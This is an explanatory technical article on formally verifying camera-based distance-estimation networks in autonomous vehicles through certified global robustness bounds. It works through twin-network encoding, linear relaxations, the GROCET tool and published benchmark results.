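# Verifying camera-based perception in connected and autonomous vehicles with certified global robustness bounds

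## Camera perception in a self-driving vehicle and what verifying it means

A connected and autonomous vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges messages with other vehicles or with roadside equipment. It gets much of its information about the road from cameras, which produce only grids of colour values. A neural network, which is a function with many numerical parameters that engineers fit to example data, turns each grid into quantities the driving software can use, such as the distance to the car ahead. Verifying this perception network means proving mathematically that its output stays within stated limits for every image in a stated set. The work described here focuses on one such limit, how far the output can move when the image changes slightly, and uses it to prove that the vehicle itself stays safe.

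### From image to acceleration

In a simple example, one car follows another along a straight road. A camera on the rear car takes a picture, and the perception network uses it to estimate the gap. A controller (here a short fixed formula) combines the estimate with the car's own speed and sets the acceleration. The car speeds up or slows down, the gap changes, and the camera takes the next picture. This cycle is a closed loop because each output affects the next input. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, simulated this set-up with a control step every tenth of a second. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar loop of sensor, perception, controller and vehicle dynamics, and compare it to the adaptive cruise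 control and lane-keeping systems already on the road.

The control loop determines how much a wrong estimate matters. If the network outputs 22 metres when the true gap is 20, the controller accelerates a little more than it should, the gap shrinks, and the next image is taken from closer up. One such error is harmless if the car has room to spare, but the same error repeated at every step may not be. Proving safety therefore requires both a bound on the network's error and an analysis of how the controller responds to errors of that size. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) criticized earlier research for treating these separately. Most studies of adversarial attacks (small, deliberately chosen input changes that cause large errors) examined only the network's output, while most proofs about controllers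 left out the perception network.

### What testing leaves open

Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that simulation and test drives, unlike formal methods, work on the complete system at full scale. But these tests can't cover all possible images. The simulated camera of 2022 produced colour images of only 24 by 48 pixels, or 3,456 numbers per image. If each number takes one of 256 values, the count of possible images has more than 8,000 digits, while the training set held 100,000 images.

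A neural network can give very different answers on similar images. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point to image classifiers whose answer changes completely under distortions that a human eye cannot detect. Even a million correct test results therefore don't establish what the network will do if one of those images changes by a single brightness step. They do support statistical statements about how often the network fails on images like the tested ones, which is enough for many purposes, but they can't show that it never fails on such images.

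A formal proof treats the network as a mathematical function whose parameters are all known. One can therefore reason about a whole set of inputs at once, much as algebra shows that the square of a real number is never negative without trying any numbers.

Nobody has a formula that gives the true distance for an arbitrary grid of pixels, so a verifier can't directly prove that a distance estimate is within one metre of the truth for every image. Cheng, Huang and colleagues identify this as a central difficulty in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, because a specification has to describe the relevant images as constraints, which is hard to do for camera scenes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a test problem that avoids this difficulty by using a second network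 to generate pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. The verifier checks that the predicted distance is close to the requested one. The input is then only five numbers, the distance and four values that vary the surroundings, but the proof applies only to generated pictures.

Robustness can be specified without knowing the true distance, because it compares the network's output on one image with its output on a slightly different image. A network that outputs 20 metres for every image is therefore perfectly robust but useless, so a robustness proof can only be one part of an argument for safety.

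### Robustness around one image and over all of them

The networks in this work are ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to get a number y, and outputs max(y, 0), so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two modes, the whole network is linear, which makes exact reasoning possible. Exact reasoning is slow, though, because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes to examine. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

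Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and x̂ a disturbed version of it. The maximum norm ‖x̂ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. The condition ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ allows every pixel value to change at once, each up or down, as long as none changes by more than δ. In the car-following simulation, δ was 2/255, or two brightness steps out of 255. The condition covers both sensor noise and deliberate attacks that stay within this limit.

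Local robustness is a statement about one given image x₀. For a network F that outputs a distance, it holds when every x̂ within δ of x₀ satisfies |F(x̂) − F(x₀)| ≤ ε. Global robustness removes the fixed image. In the form that Wang and colleagues used in 2022, the network is (δ, ε)-globally robust over an input domain X, a stated set of images, if

for all x and x̂ in X: ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ implies |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ ε.

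The smallest ε that makes this true is the worst case the network can produce for that δ.

A toy network from the same paper makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs a and b, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = max(a + 0.5b, 0), h₂ = max(−0.5a + b, 0), output = max(h₁ − h₂, 0).

When δ = 0.1, the output at (0, 0) is 0, and no permitted change raises it above 0.125, which it reaches at (0.1, 0.05). The points (0.5, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7) differ by 0.1 in each coordinate, and their outputs are 0.35 and 0.55. This difference of 0.2 is the largest possible anywhere in the domain for this δ. Checking only the origin would understate the worst-case change by more than a third.

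Global robustness compares two runs of the same network, and both inputs can vary. One run is enough to violate a requirement such as "the output never exceeds 100 metres", but showing that global robustness fails takes two, because the fault is in the difference between their outputs. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call this a two-safety property. They call local robustness, where one of the two images stays fixed, an ordinary safety property.

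Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness because both inputs can vary. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz and colleagues encoded two full copies of the network, which doubled the number of variables and ReLUs. The larger domain also made the problem harder, because a solver can treat a neuron as linear if it stays on or stays off throughout the region being checked, and far fewer neurons do so across a whole domain than near one image. Katz and colleagues' solver could handle several hundred neurons for local robustness and a few dozen for global. The verification competition's shared file format long had no way to express a property that applies one network twice. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version, released in 2026, was designed to allow such properties.

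Two terms describe how far to trust a verification method. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define them in a line: a method is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. A search for adversarial examples that reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete, since a robust network has none to find. It isn't sound, because the search may simply have missed one. For safety, soundness is the one that cannot go. (Their paper is mainly a warning that verifiers reason about an ideal network with exact arithmetic, which differs from the software a computer runs.)

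The worst-case ε can be bounded from both sides. A search for bad perturbations gives an attack lower bound, since the true ε is at least as large as any change the search finds. A sound calculation gives a certified bound, or over-approximation, which is never below the true ε. In the toy network, the true ε is 0.2, a search around the origin alone gives 0.125, and one of the fast approximate calculations in the 2022 paper gives 0.275. The solvers tested in that paper could not compute the exact value for large networks, so the only way to judge how tight the certified bound is there is by its gap from the attack lower bound.

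### Why checking image by image is not enough

Tools for verifying local robustness are much more mature than those for global robustness, but whether they are enough depends on the safety question. Wang and colleagues (2021) distinguish two such questions. The first, asked at runtime, is whether the car will stay safe for the next few seconds given its current camera image. The second is asked at design time, when there is no current image, and is whether the car will always stay safe, whatever images the camera delivers.

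Wang and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that running a local check on every image as it arrives would take too long on board most practical systems, even with approximate methods. They add that a faster check would not solve the problem. Showing that there will be no collision in the next three seconds requires a limit on the network's errors over those three seconds, and the images from that period don't exist yet.

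An engineer could instead check a large collection of recorded images before the car ships and take the worst result. That result is only an estimate, because the car will encounter images outside the collection. Dividing the entire input domain into small regions and checking each one would cover every possible image, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. For the 24-by-48 camera, splitting each value's range in half already gives 2³⁴⁵⁶ regions, a number with more than a thousand digits, and each region would still be far wider than two brightness steps.

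The 2021 paper notes that one can instead compute a limit over a smaller set of images around the current one. This limit is usually much less pessimistic than one over all images, but whoever uses it must also prove that the camera's images stay inside that set for the whole period, which moves part of the difficulty into the proof about the car.

### The proposal

The state estimation error is the gap between the true state of the system, such as the distance to the car ahead, and the network's estimate of it. In their 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues observed that bounding this error at design time, over all images the camera might deliver, is equivalent to analysing the network's global robustness. This holds if the network is perfectly accurate on undisturbed images, which they explicitly assumed for their runtime method. They had no method for the design-time problem and described existing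 methods as limited to small, simple networks. The 2022 paper introduced a method that computes a certified bound by coupling two copies of the network, and applied it to the car-following case.

The general claim for CAVs comes from a survey chapter by Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023), including Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. After summarising the 2022 algorithm, they write that over-approximated global robustness can be used to enable formal verification of the perception networks in CAV systems. They make this claim in one sentence and report no experiment for it, so its support is the 2022 case study. The word "enable" also makes the claim modest, since it implies that the bound is one part of a proof. The claim concerns camera perception. The chapter describes messages from other vehicles as a way to extend the range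 of perception, but the calculation does not use them.

An over-approximation is enough because a car that provably stays safe under every distance error up to 0.275 also stays safe under every error up to 0.2. The main complaint against the approach is that a loose bound can make the proof fail for a car that is in fact safe. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) call it typical to bound the perception error and then verify the system under that bound, but warn that the resulting guarantee can be drastically conservative, so they let the bound vary with the state of the system. Mitra and colleagues think one uniform error limit works in fairly stationary surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary more. Both criticisms concern how often a proof will succeed, not whether a successful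 proof is correct.

For a chosen δ and input domain, an algorithm computes a certified ε, which caps the perturbation error, the part of the distance error that disturbed pixels can add. The network is also somewhat wrong on clean images, so an engineer adds an allowance for this accuracy error, which has to come from some other source. The sum is the error budget. A proof from control theory then shows that a car that starts with a safe gap and speed keeps them, however the errors vary within the budget from one step to the next and whatever the car in front does within its assumed limits. This guarantee applies to a real car only as far as the camera's images lie in the input domain, the disturbances stay below δ, the vehicle moves as the equations assume, and the onboard software computes the function in the proof.

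## Computing a global bound with two coupled copies of the network

Finding a network's true ε means searching for the permitted pair of images whose outputs are furthest apart, which is an optimization problem. The exact solvers that Wang and colleagues tried in 2022 ran out of time on a network with 64 hidden neurons. Their own method replaces this problem with many smaller, easier ones, and any inaccuracy can only make the bound too large.

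### The exact problem

The two-copy encoding goes back to the 2017 paper on Reluplex, a solver for questions about ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues used it there to check whether any two inputs within δ of each other have outputs more than ε apart.

Wang and colleagues wanted the smallest ε that holds, which turns the check into a maximization:

maximize |F(x̂) − F(x)|, where x and x̂ are in X and ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

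The unknowns are the pixel values of both images and the values of all neurons in both copies. Most of the constraints are linear. Each pixel has a lower and an upper limit, the two images differ by at most δ in each pixel, and each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If everything were linear, this would be a linear program (LP), which standard software solves quickly even when it is large.

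The ReLUs are the exception, because the graph of max(y, 0) has a kink. They do fit into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron receives a number y between p and q, where p is negative and q is positive, and outputs x = max(y, 0). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, express this with an extra variable z that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

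x ≥ 0, x ≥ y, x ≤ q·z, x ≤ y − p(1 − z).

If z = 1, the last inequality becomes x ≤ y. With x ≥ y, this gives x = y, so the neuron is on. If z = 0, the third inequality becomes x ≤ 0, so x = 0 and the neuron is off. A neuron whose y can never change sign needs no z, since it is always on or always off. Tjeng and colleagues relied heavily on this when they verified local robustness for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Over a whole input domain, it removes far fewer z variables.

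Once every z is fixed, the remaining problem is an LP. Finding the best values of z is hard, and according to *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the best known MILP algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Two copies of a network with n switching neurons have 2n of these variables and so up to 4ⁿ combinations of values, compared with 2ⁿ for a single copy. For 64 neurons, 4ⁿ has 39 digits. Solvers can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, which lets them handle larger networks before exponential growth makes the problem intractable.

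The toy network from the previous section, with h₁ = max(a + 0.5b, 0), h₂ = max(−0.5a + b, 0) and output max(h₁ − h₂, 0), is small enough to solve exactly. All three neurons can switch, so the two copies need six z variables, which have at most 64 combinations of values. For δ = 0.1 the answer is 0.2, as given earlier.

This can also be checked by hand. Where all three neurons are on, the output equals (a + 0.5b) − (−0.5a + b) = 1.5a − 0.5b. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes the output by 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2, the largest change possible there. Where h₂ is off and the output is positive, the output equals a + 0.5b and can change by at most 0.15. Everywhere else the output is zero. The output can't differ by more than 0.2 between two inputs in different regions either, because it changes at one of these rates at every point on the straight line between them.

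### Why separate approximations fail

One common way to avoid the exponential cost when verifying a single network is to decompose it into smaller sub-networks. The verifier computes the output range of one sub-network and uses it as the input range of the next, so no single problem contains many ReLUs.

Relaxation keeps the network whole but lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an LP. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, this is the same as replacing the ReLU with three linear limits:

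x ≥ 0, x ≥ y, x ≤ q(y − p)/(q − p).

In the (x, y) plane, these limits enclose a triangle with corners at (p, 0), (0, 0) and (q, q). The true ReLU runs along the two lower sides, but the LP allows any point in the triangle.

Both techniques allow every behavior of the real network, plus some it can't produce. The maximum over this larger set is therefore at least as large as the true maximum, so the results are sound.

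Applying either technique to the two copies separately gives very poor global bounds. With decomposition, a + 0.5b and −0.5a + b both lie between −1.5 and 1.5 in the toy network, so both hidden neurons output values between 0 and 1.5 in either copy. The last sub-network receives only these ranges. They allow h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0 in one copy, which gives an output of 1.5, and h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.5 in the other, which gives 0. The resulting bound is 1.5, or 7.5 times the true value. It would still be 1.5 if the two inputs were identical (δ = 0), because the ranges contain no information about how close the inputs are.

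The relaxation treats the ReLUs of the two copies independently, even though it keeps the networks' inputs within δ of each other. Suppose both copies receive a = b = 0. The first hidden neuron then has input y = 0 and a true output of 0 in both copies. But the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.75 at y = 0, so in the LP the neuron's output can be 0 in one copy and 0.75 in the other. Wang and colleagues report a range from −2.85 to 1.5 for the difference between the relaxed outputs. The 2.85 is probably an error, since they also give 0 to 1.44 as the range of each output, and two numbers in that range can't be 2.85 apart. But even a difference of 1.44 would be about seven times too large.

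### A distance variable at every neuron

Wang and colleagues solve this by linking the copies at every hidden neuron as well as at the inputs and outputs. They call the arrangement interleaving twin-network encoding. Let y be the number a neuron receives in the first copy and x its output, and let ŷ and x̂ be the same quantities in the second copy. The encoding adds two distance variables:

Δy = ŷ − y and Δx = x̂ − x.

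The weighted sums are easy to rewrite in terms of distances. Both copies use the same weights and the same added constant, so the constant cancels in the subtraction. Each Δy is then the weighted sum of the previous layer's Δx values. The ReLU step becomes

Δx = relu(y + Δy) − relu(y),

where relu(y) stands for max(y, 0). This relation replaces the second copy's own ReLU.

Nothing has been approximated yet, so an exact solver would return the same answer as before. Approximating the new relation helps because the approximation applies to the difference between two nearby values, which is small when δ is small, rather than to two values that each have a wide range.

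The ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, and it never rises faster than the input. This gives linear limits on Δx. When Δy is positive, Δx lies between 0 and Δy. Δx equals Δy if y is positive, 0 if y + Δy is negative, and a value in between if the input crosses zero. When Δy is negative, the same reasoning puts Δx between Δy and 0.

The possible points (Δy, Δx) fill two triangles that touch at the origin. Let l be the smaller of 0 and the minimum possible Δy, and let u be the larger of 0 and the maximum possible Δy. The left triangle has corners (0, 0), (l, 0) and (l, l), and the right triangle has corners (0, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u).

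An LP can't use this shape directly, because its allowed region can't have notches. The tightest region it can use is the parallelogram that encloses both triangles. Its upper edge runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so it rises by u over a horizontal distance of u − l. Its lower edge runs from (l, l) to (u, 0) and rises by −l over the same distance. This gives the two limits in the 2022 paper:

l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

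The parallelogram contains some impossible points. When Δy = 0, the two copies receive the same number, so Δx must be 0, but the limits allow Δx to be as large as −lu/(u − l). In the toy network, where l = −0.15 and u = 0.15 for both hidden neurons, this error is 0.075, compared with 0.75 for separate relaxation. More importantly, l and u shrink as δ shrinks, so the error disappears as δ approaches zero, unlike the error from separate relaxation.

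Neither limit contains y, so both hold for any image the first copy receives, and one pair of inequalities per neuron covers every image in the domain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a faster successor on the same limits in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*. They note that it doesn't propagate the constants of the linear layers, so without further refinement its bound depends only on the network's weights and δ.

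Leaving y out also makes the limits looser than necessary, since a neuron's actual range often rules out part of the parallelogram. For example, if a neuron's input is negative in both copies, its output is 0 in both, so Δx = 0 however large Δy is. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a later verifier, RaVeN, that keeps the 2022 limits and tightens them with such information. Their own verifier also uses these limits.

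### The toy network with coupled copies

Coupling improves both techniques. For decomposition, the first step is to find the ranges of the hidden distances. Write Δa and Δb for the changes in the two inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. Then

Δy₁ = Δa + 0.5Δb and Δy₂ = −0.5Δa + Δb,

and both lie between −0.15 and 0.15. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ lie in the same range. The last neuron receives s = h₁ − h₂, and its change Δs = Δh₁ − Δh₂ is therefore between −0.3 and 0.3. This gives an output bound of 0.3, which is 1.5 times the true value.

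The remaining excess comes from combining extremes that can't occur together. Reaching 0.3 would require Δh₁ = 0.15, which needs Δb = 0.1, and Δh₂ = −0.15, which needs Δb = −0.1.

Relaxation avoids this contradiction because the LP keeps Δa and Δb as variables throughout. With l = −0.15 and u = 0.15, the limits for the hidden neurons become

Δh₁ ≤ 0.5(Δy₁ + 0.15) and Δh₂ ≥ 0.5(Δy₂ − 0.15).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

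Δs ≤ 0.5(Δy₁ − Δy₂) + 0.15.

Since Δy₁ − Δy₂ = 1.5Δa − 0.5Δb, which is at most 0.2, Δs is at most 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25. The output neuron has its own ReLU, and for its limits Wang and colleagues use the range from −0.3 to 0.3 for Δs. The change in the output is then at most

0.5(Δs + 0.3) ≤ 0.5(0.25 + 0.3) = 0.275.

By symmetry it is at least −0.275. This is 1.38 times the true value.

The extra 0.075 comes from the limits on Δh₁ and the output neuron. The LP's worst case is Δa = 0.1 and Δb = −0.1, which gives Δy₁ = 0.05 and Δy₂ = −0.15. At this point, the true Δh₁ can't exceed 0.05, but its limit allows 0.1, which adds 0.05. The limit on Δh₂ is exact. The output neuron's limit allows 0.275 although Δs is only 0.25, which adds the other 0.025.

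A tighter range for Δs would remove that last part. The relaxation gives a range of −0.25 to 0.25 for Δs, and using this range instead of ±0.3 for the output neuron makes the bound 0.5(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. Tight ranges for the early neurons therefore tighten every later limit.

### The layer-by-layer algorithm

The full algorithm combines decomposition and relaxation. It starts with the known input ranges, where each pixel lies within its limits in X and each input distance lies between −δ and δ. It then goes through the network layer by layer and does the following for each neuron in turn.

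1. Take the sub-network that ends at this neuron's y and starts a fixed number of layers earlier, and couple two copies of it.
2. Find the smallest and largest possible y and Δy, given the ranges already computed for the earlier layers.
3. Use these to set the ReLU limits for the neuron, and find the smallest and largest possible x and Δx.

Each range has two ends, so bounding a neuron requires up to eight small optimization problems. After the last layer, the certified ε is the larger absolute value of the two extreme output distances.

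The fixed number of layers, W, works like a sliding window. Near the input, where there are fewer than W layers to go back, the sub-network starts at the input. (The published pseudocode takes the larger of the layer number and W at this step, but the smaller must be intended, because a sub-network can't begin before the input.) A wide window keeps more of the dependence between neurons, such as the conflict over Δb in the toy network, but makes each problem bigger. Wang and colleagues used W = 2 for their small networks and W = 3 for the larger ones.

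If every ReLU is relaxed, the small problems are all LPs, with no whole-number variables. Wang and colleagues warn that this may be too inaccurate, so they use selective refinement, which keeps the exact ReLU relation for a limited number of neurons, r, and relaxes the rest. They choose the r neurons with the highest scores, where the score measures how far apart the relaxed limits can be. For the distance relation, the score is the larger of |l| and |u|. For the ordinary triangle, it is −pq/(q − p), the triangle's height at y = 0.

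The toy network shows that this score is a rough guide. Both hidden neurons have a distance score of 0.15, so they tie. Suppose one keeps the exact relation for the first hidden neuron. When Δy₁ is positive, Δh₁ is then at most Δy₁, so

Δs ≤ Δy₁ − 0.5(Δy₂ − 0.15) = 1.25Δa + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

A negative Δy₁ gives less. The bound falls from 0.25 to the exact answer of 0.2. Refining the second hidden neuron instead leaves the bound at 0.25, because that neuron's limit was already exact at the worst point. The score measures the error at a neuron but not how much that error affects the output. Fukuda and colleagues estimate that effect when they choose a neuron to work on.

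The bound is sound for any choice of W and r. The input ranges are correct by assumption. If the ranges up to some layer contain every value the real network can produce, then each small problem for the next layer allows at least everything the real network does, so its minimum and maximum enclose the true values. By induction, the ranges are correct at every layer up to the output.

The computation time is also much easier to control. The time to solve one MILP is exponential only in the number of integer variables, which now depends on r, not on the size of the network. The number of MILPs is proportional to the number of neurons, so doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the total time if the sub-networks stay the same size.

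A more recent experiment on single networks supports spending effort on the early layers. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) also computes bounds layer by layer, with a small number of exact ReLUs for each neuron. In a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the third layer's bounds were much tighter when the second layer's bounds were computed this way than when they came from a plain LP. The paper gives this as the reason to solve many small problems, one for each neuron, rather than a few large ones at the output.

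### Results on trained networks

Wang and colleagues ran their method with the commercial solver Gurobi on a desktop-class machine with a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory. They first trained five small networks, each with two hidden layers, on Auto MPG, a dataset for predicting cars' fuel consumption. They set δ to 0.001. The first four networks were small enough for at least one exact method to finish within a day.

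| Hidden neurons | Reluplex time | Exact MILP time | Coupled method time | Exact ε | Certified ε | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 13% |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 | 37% |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 32% |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 40% |

The exact MILP was faster than the approximation on the three smallest networks, but its time rose from under a second at 16 neurons to over a minute at 32. At 64 neurons, neither exact method finished within 24 hours, while the coupled method took 50 seconds.

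The larger networks classify handwritten MNIST digits, with δ = 2/255. They have one to three convolutional layers, in which each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, followed by fully connected layers. For these networks and the 64-neuron one, Wang and colleagues compare against a lower bound found by attacking the images in the dataset with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that changes the output most while staying within δ. The paper lists two of the ten outputs for each digit network and describes the others as similar.

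| Network | Hidden neurons | Time | Attack lower bound | Certified ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 64 | 50 s | 0.0452 | 0.0731 | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 1 convolutional layer | 1,416 | 4.8 h | 0.347 and 0.300 | 0.578 and 0.572 | 1.7 and 1.9 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 3,872 | 3.3 h | 0.453 and 0.420 | 0.874 and 0.723 | 1.9 and 1.7 |
| MNIST, 3 convolutional layers | 5,824 | 3.5 h | 0.519 and 0.407 | 1.521 and 1.175 | 2.9 and 2.9 |

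The smallest digit network took the longest per neuron, at about 12 seconds compared with 2 seconds for the largest. The paper doesn't explain why, but the cause is probably the structure of the networks. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on few earlier neurons, so it has a small sub-network. If so, the number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of certification time.

A limit on how far each score can move isn't really the right property for a digit classifier, because what matters is whether its answer changes. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) make this objection to Wang and colleagues' definition in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. They propose instead finding the lowest confidence above which a given perturbation can never change the classification. The objection doesn't apply to a network that estimates a distance, because the controller uses the estimate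 itself.

### How to read the gap between the two bounds

For the first listed output of the largest digit network, the true ε lies between 0.519 and 1.521, so the certified bound overstates it by at most a factor of 2.9. The actual factor may be much smaller, since a large gap can come from either a loose certificate or a weak search.

The search probably misses a lot. It starts only from images in the dataset, so it can miss the worst case, as the search around the origin did in the toy network. For their own property, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen found that lower bounds from their verifier were on average 9.2 times higher than those from sampling a dataset, and 25.6 times higher than those from sampling random inputs. These factors don't transfer to the 2022 networks, where the property is different and the search follows gradients, but they show that a lower bound based on samples can be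 far below the true value.

The two bounds also cover different sets of images. The certified bound holds over the whole input domain, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that properties like this one cover meaningless noise as well as real pictures. If the largest output change happens on an image that looks like static, a search that starts from handwritten digits is unlikely to find it, but the certified bound must still account for it.

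There is also some evidence that the certified bound is loose. The ratio is between 1.6 and 1.9 for the networks with up to two convolutional layers and rises to 2.9 for the deepest one. This is what we would expect if each additional layer of relaxed ReLUs adds its own error, but a search that gets worse with depth would produce the same pattern. We can't tell which explanation is right from the exact results, because they cover only networks with two hidden layers and at most 32 neurons. For those networks, the certified bound exceeds the exact value by 13 to 40 percent.

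A safety proof depends on where the controller's error tolerance falls relative to the two bounds. Suppose the largest network's first output were a distance in metres. The certificate would cover a controller that is safe under any perturbation error up to 1.6 metres, regardless of the gap between the bounds. If the controller could tolerate only 0.4 metres, a tighter certificate would not help, because the search has already found a pair of images whose outputs differ by 0.519. The options would then be to retrain the network, reduce δ, restrict the input domain or change the controller. At a tolerance of 1 metre, the question would stay open, and a tighter calculation would be worth the computing time. In the same paper's cruise-control example, the certified value was small enough to complete the safety proof.

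## Larger networks: bound propagation, splitting and robust training

The 2022 method solves up to eight small optimization problems for every neuron, and it took three and a half hours on a network with 5,824 neurons. Later that year, Wang and colleagues published GROCET, a successor that replaces the solver with matrix arithmetic that a graphics processor (GPU) does quickly. The same arithmetic yields gradients, so an engineer can also train a network to have a small bound.

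### Propagating limits from the output to the input

GROCET keeps the 2022 method's distance variables and two limits on each ReLU. It rewrites the difference between the two outputs, Δout, in terms of the differences one layer earlier, and repeats this until only the pixel changes remain.

As before, linear layers need no approximation. At a ReLU whose input difference Δy lies between l and u, the tool uses the limits from the previous section, written as a slope times Δy plus a constant:

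Δx ≤ [u/(u − l)]·Δy − lu/(u − l)

Δx ≥ [−l/(u − l)]·Δy + lu/(u − l)

To find the largest possible Δout, it uses the upper limit wherever Δx has a positive coefficient and the lower limit wherever the coefficient is negative. (The GROCET paper prints these two limits under each other's labels. The versions here follow the 2022 derivation.)

In the toy network with δ = 0.1, the output neuron receives Δs = Δh₁ − Δh₂, which lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Its upper limit is therefore

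Δout ≤ 0.5Δs + 0.125 = 0.5Δh₁ − 0.5Δh₂ + 0.125.

Δh₁ has a positive coefficient, so its upper limit, 0.5Δy₁ + 0.075, takes its place. Δh₂ has a negative one, so its lower limit, 0.5Δy₂ − 0.075, takes its place. This gives

Δout ≤ 0.25(Δy₁ − Δy₂) + 0.2 = 0.375Δa − 0.125Δb + 0.2.

The worst pixel changes are Δa = 0.1 and Δb = −0.1, and they give a bound of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. The linear program gave the same bound, and the true value is 0.2.

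For any network, the result has the form Δout ≤ C·Δx + d, where Δx lists the pixel changes and C has one coefficient per pixel value. No pixel changes by more than δ, so the right-hand side is at most ‖C‖₁δ + d, where ‖C‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The same procedure with the two limits exchanged gives Δout ≥ A·Δx + b, and so a lower bound of −‖A‖₁δ + b. The certified ε is the larger of the two bounds in absolute value.

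The tool also needs l and u for every ReLU. It finds them layer by layer, starting from the first, by treating each neuron's input as the output of a shorter network and running the same backward pass on it. One pass handles a whole layer of neurons at once, which is why a GPU helps so much. GROCET also covers max pooling, a common step in image networks that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, because max(t, r) = r + max(t − r, 0) turns it into a ReLU and two linear steps.

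### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Most of the looseness comes from ReLUs whose Δy can be either positive or negative, because their parallelogram covers more than the two triangles of possible values. GROCET therefore splits some neurons into the cases Δy ≥ 0 and Δy ≤ 0. Each case needs only one triangle, given by 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy in the first case and Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0 in the second. The worse of the two results is a valid bound for the whole problem.

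In the toy network, splitting the first hidden neuron on the sign of Δy₁ removes all of the slack in the bound. If Δy₁ ≥ 0, then Δh₁ is at most Δy₁, and Δs is at most 0.2. If Δy₁ ≤ 0, then Δh₁ is at most 0, and Δs is at most 0.15. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so the output can't rise by more than 0.2 in either case.

A linear program would add Δy₁ ≥ 0 to its constraints. GROCET doesn't use a solver, so it instead adds a term β·Δy₁ to the upper bound, with β ≥ 0. This term is never negative where the constraint holds, so the bound stays valid for any such β. Gradient descent searches for the β that gives the smallest bound, and the result is sound even if the search stops early.

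Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 20 neurons can produce about a million. In a network with thousands of neurons, a verifier never comes close to splitting them all.

### Results on digits and on colour photographs

Wang and colleagues compared GROCET with the 2022 method on the earlier paper's three networks for digits and on two new networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set δ to 2/255 for the digits and 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, for the photographs. The table gives the first of the two outputs they list for each network.

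| Network | Hidden neurons | Attack lower bound | 2022 method | GROCET | GROCET bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 convolutional layer | 1,416 | 0.347 | 0.578 (4.8 h) | 0.446 (0.3 h) | 1.3 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers | 3,872 | 0.453 | 0.874 (3.3 h) | 0.718 (1.3 h) | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 3 convolutional layers | 5,824 | 0.519 | 1.521 (3.5 h) | 1.412 (2.8 h) | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 6,352 | 0.817 | 291 (5.7 h) | 261 (1 h) | 319 |
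| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 10,816 | 1.136 | 1,287 (31 h) | 848 (28 h) | 746 |

The gains on the digits are modest and shrink as the network gets deeper. The running times aren't directly comparable, because the 2022 method ran on a four-core desktop processor and GROCET ran on a GPU.

The results on photographs are of no practical use. For the largest network, the certificate allows a class score to change by up to 848, while the strongest attack changed it by 1.136. The attack may well be weak, but that would explain the gap only if the true worst case were hundreds of times larger than the change the attack found.

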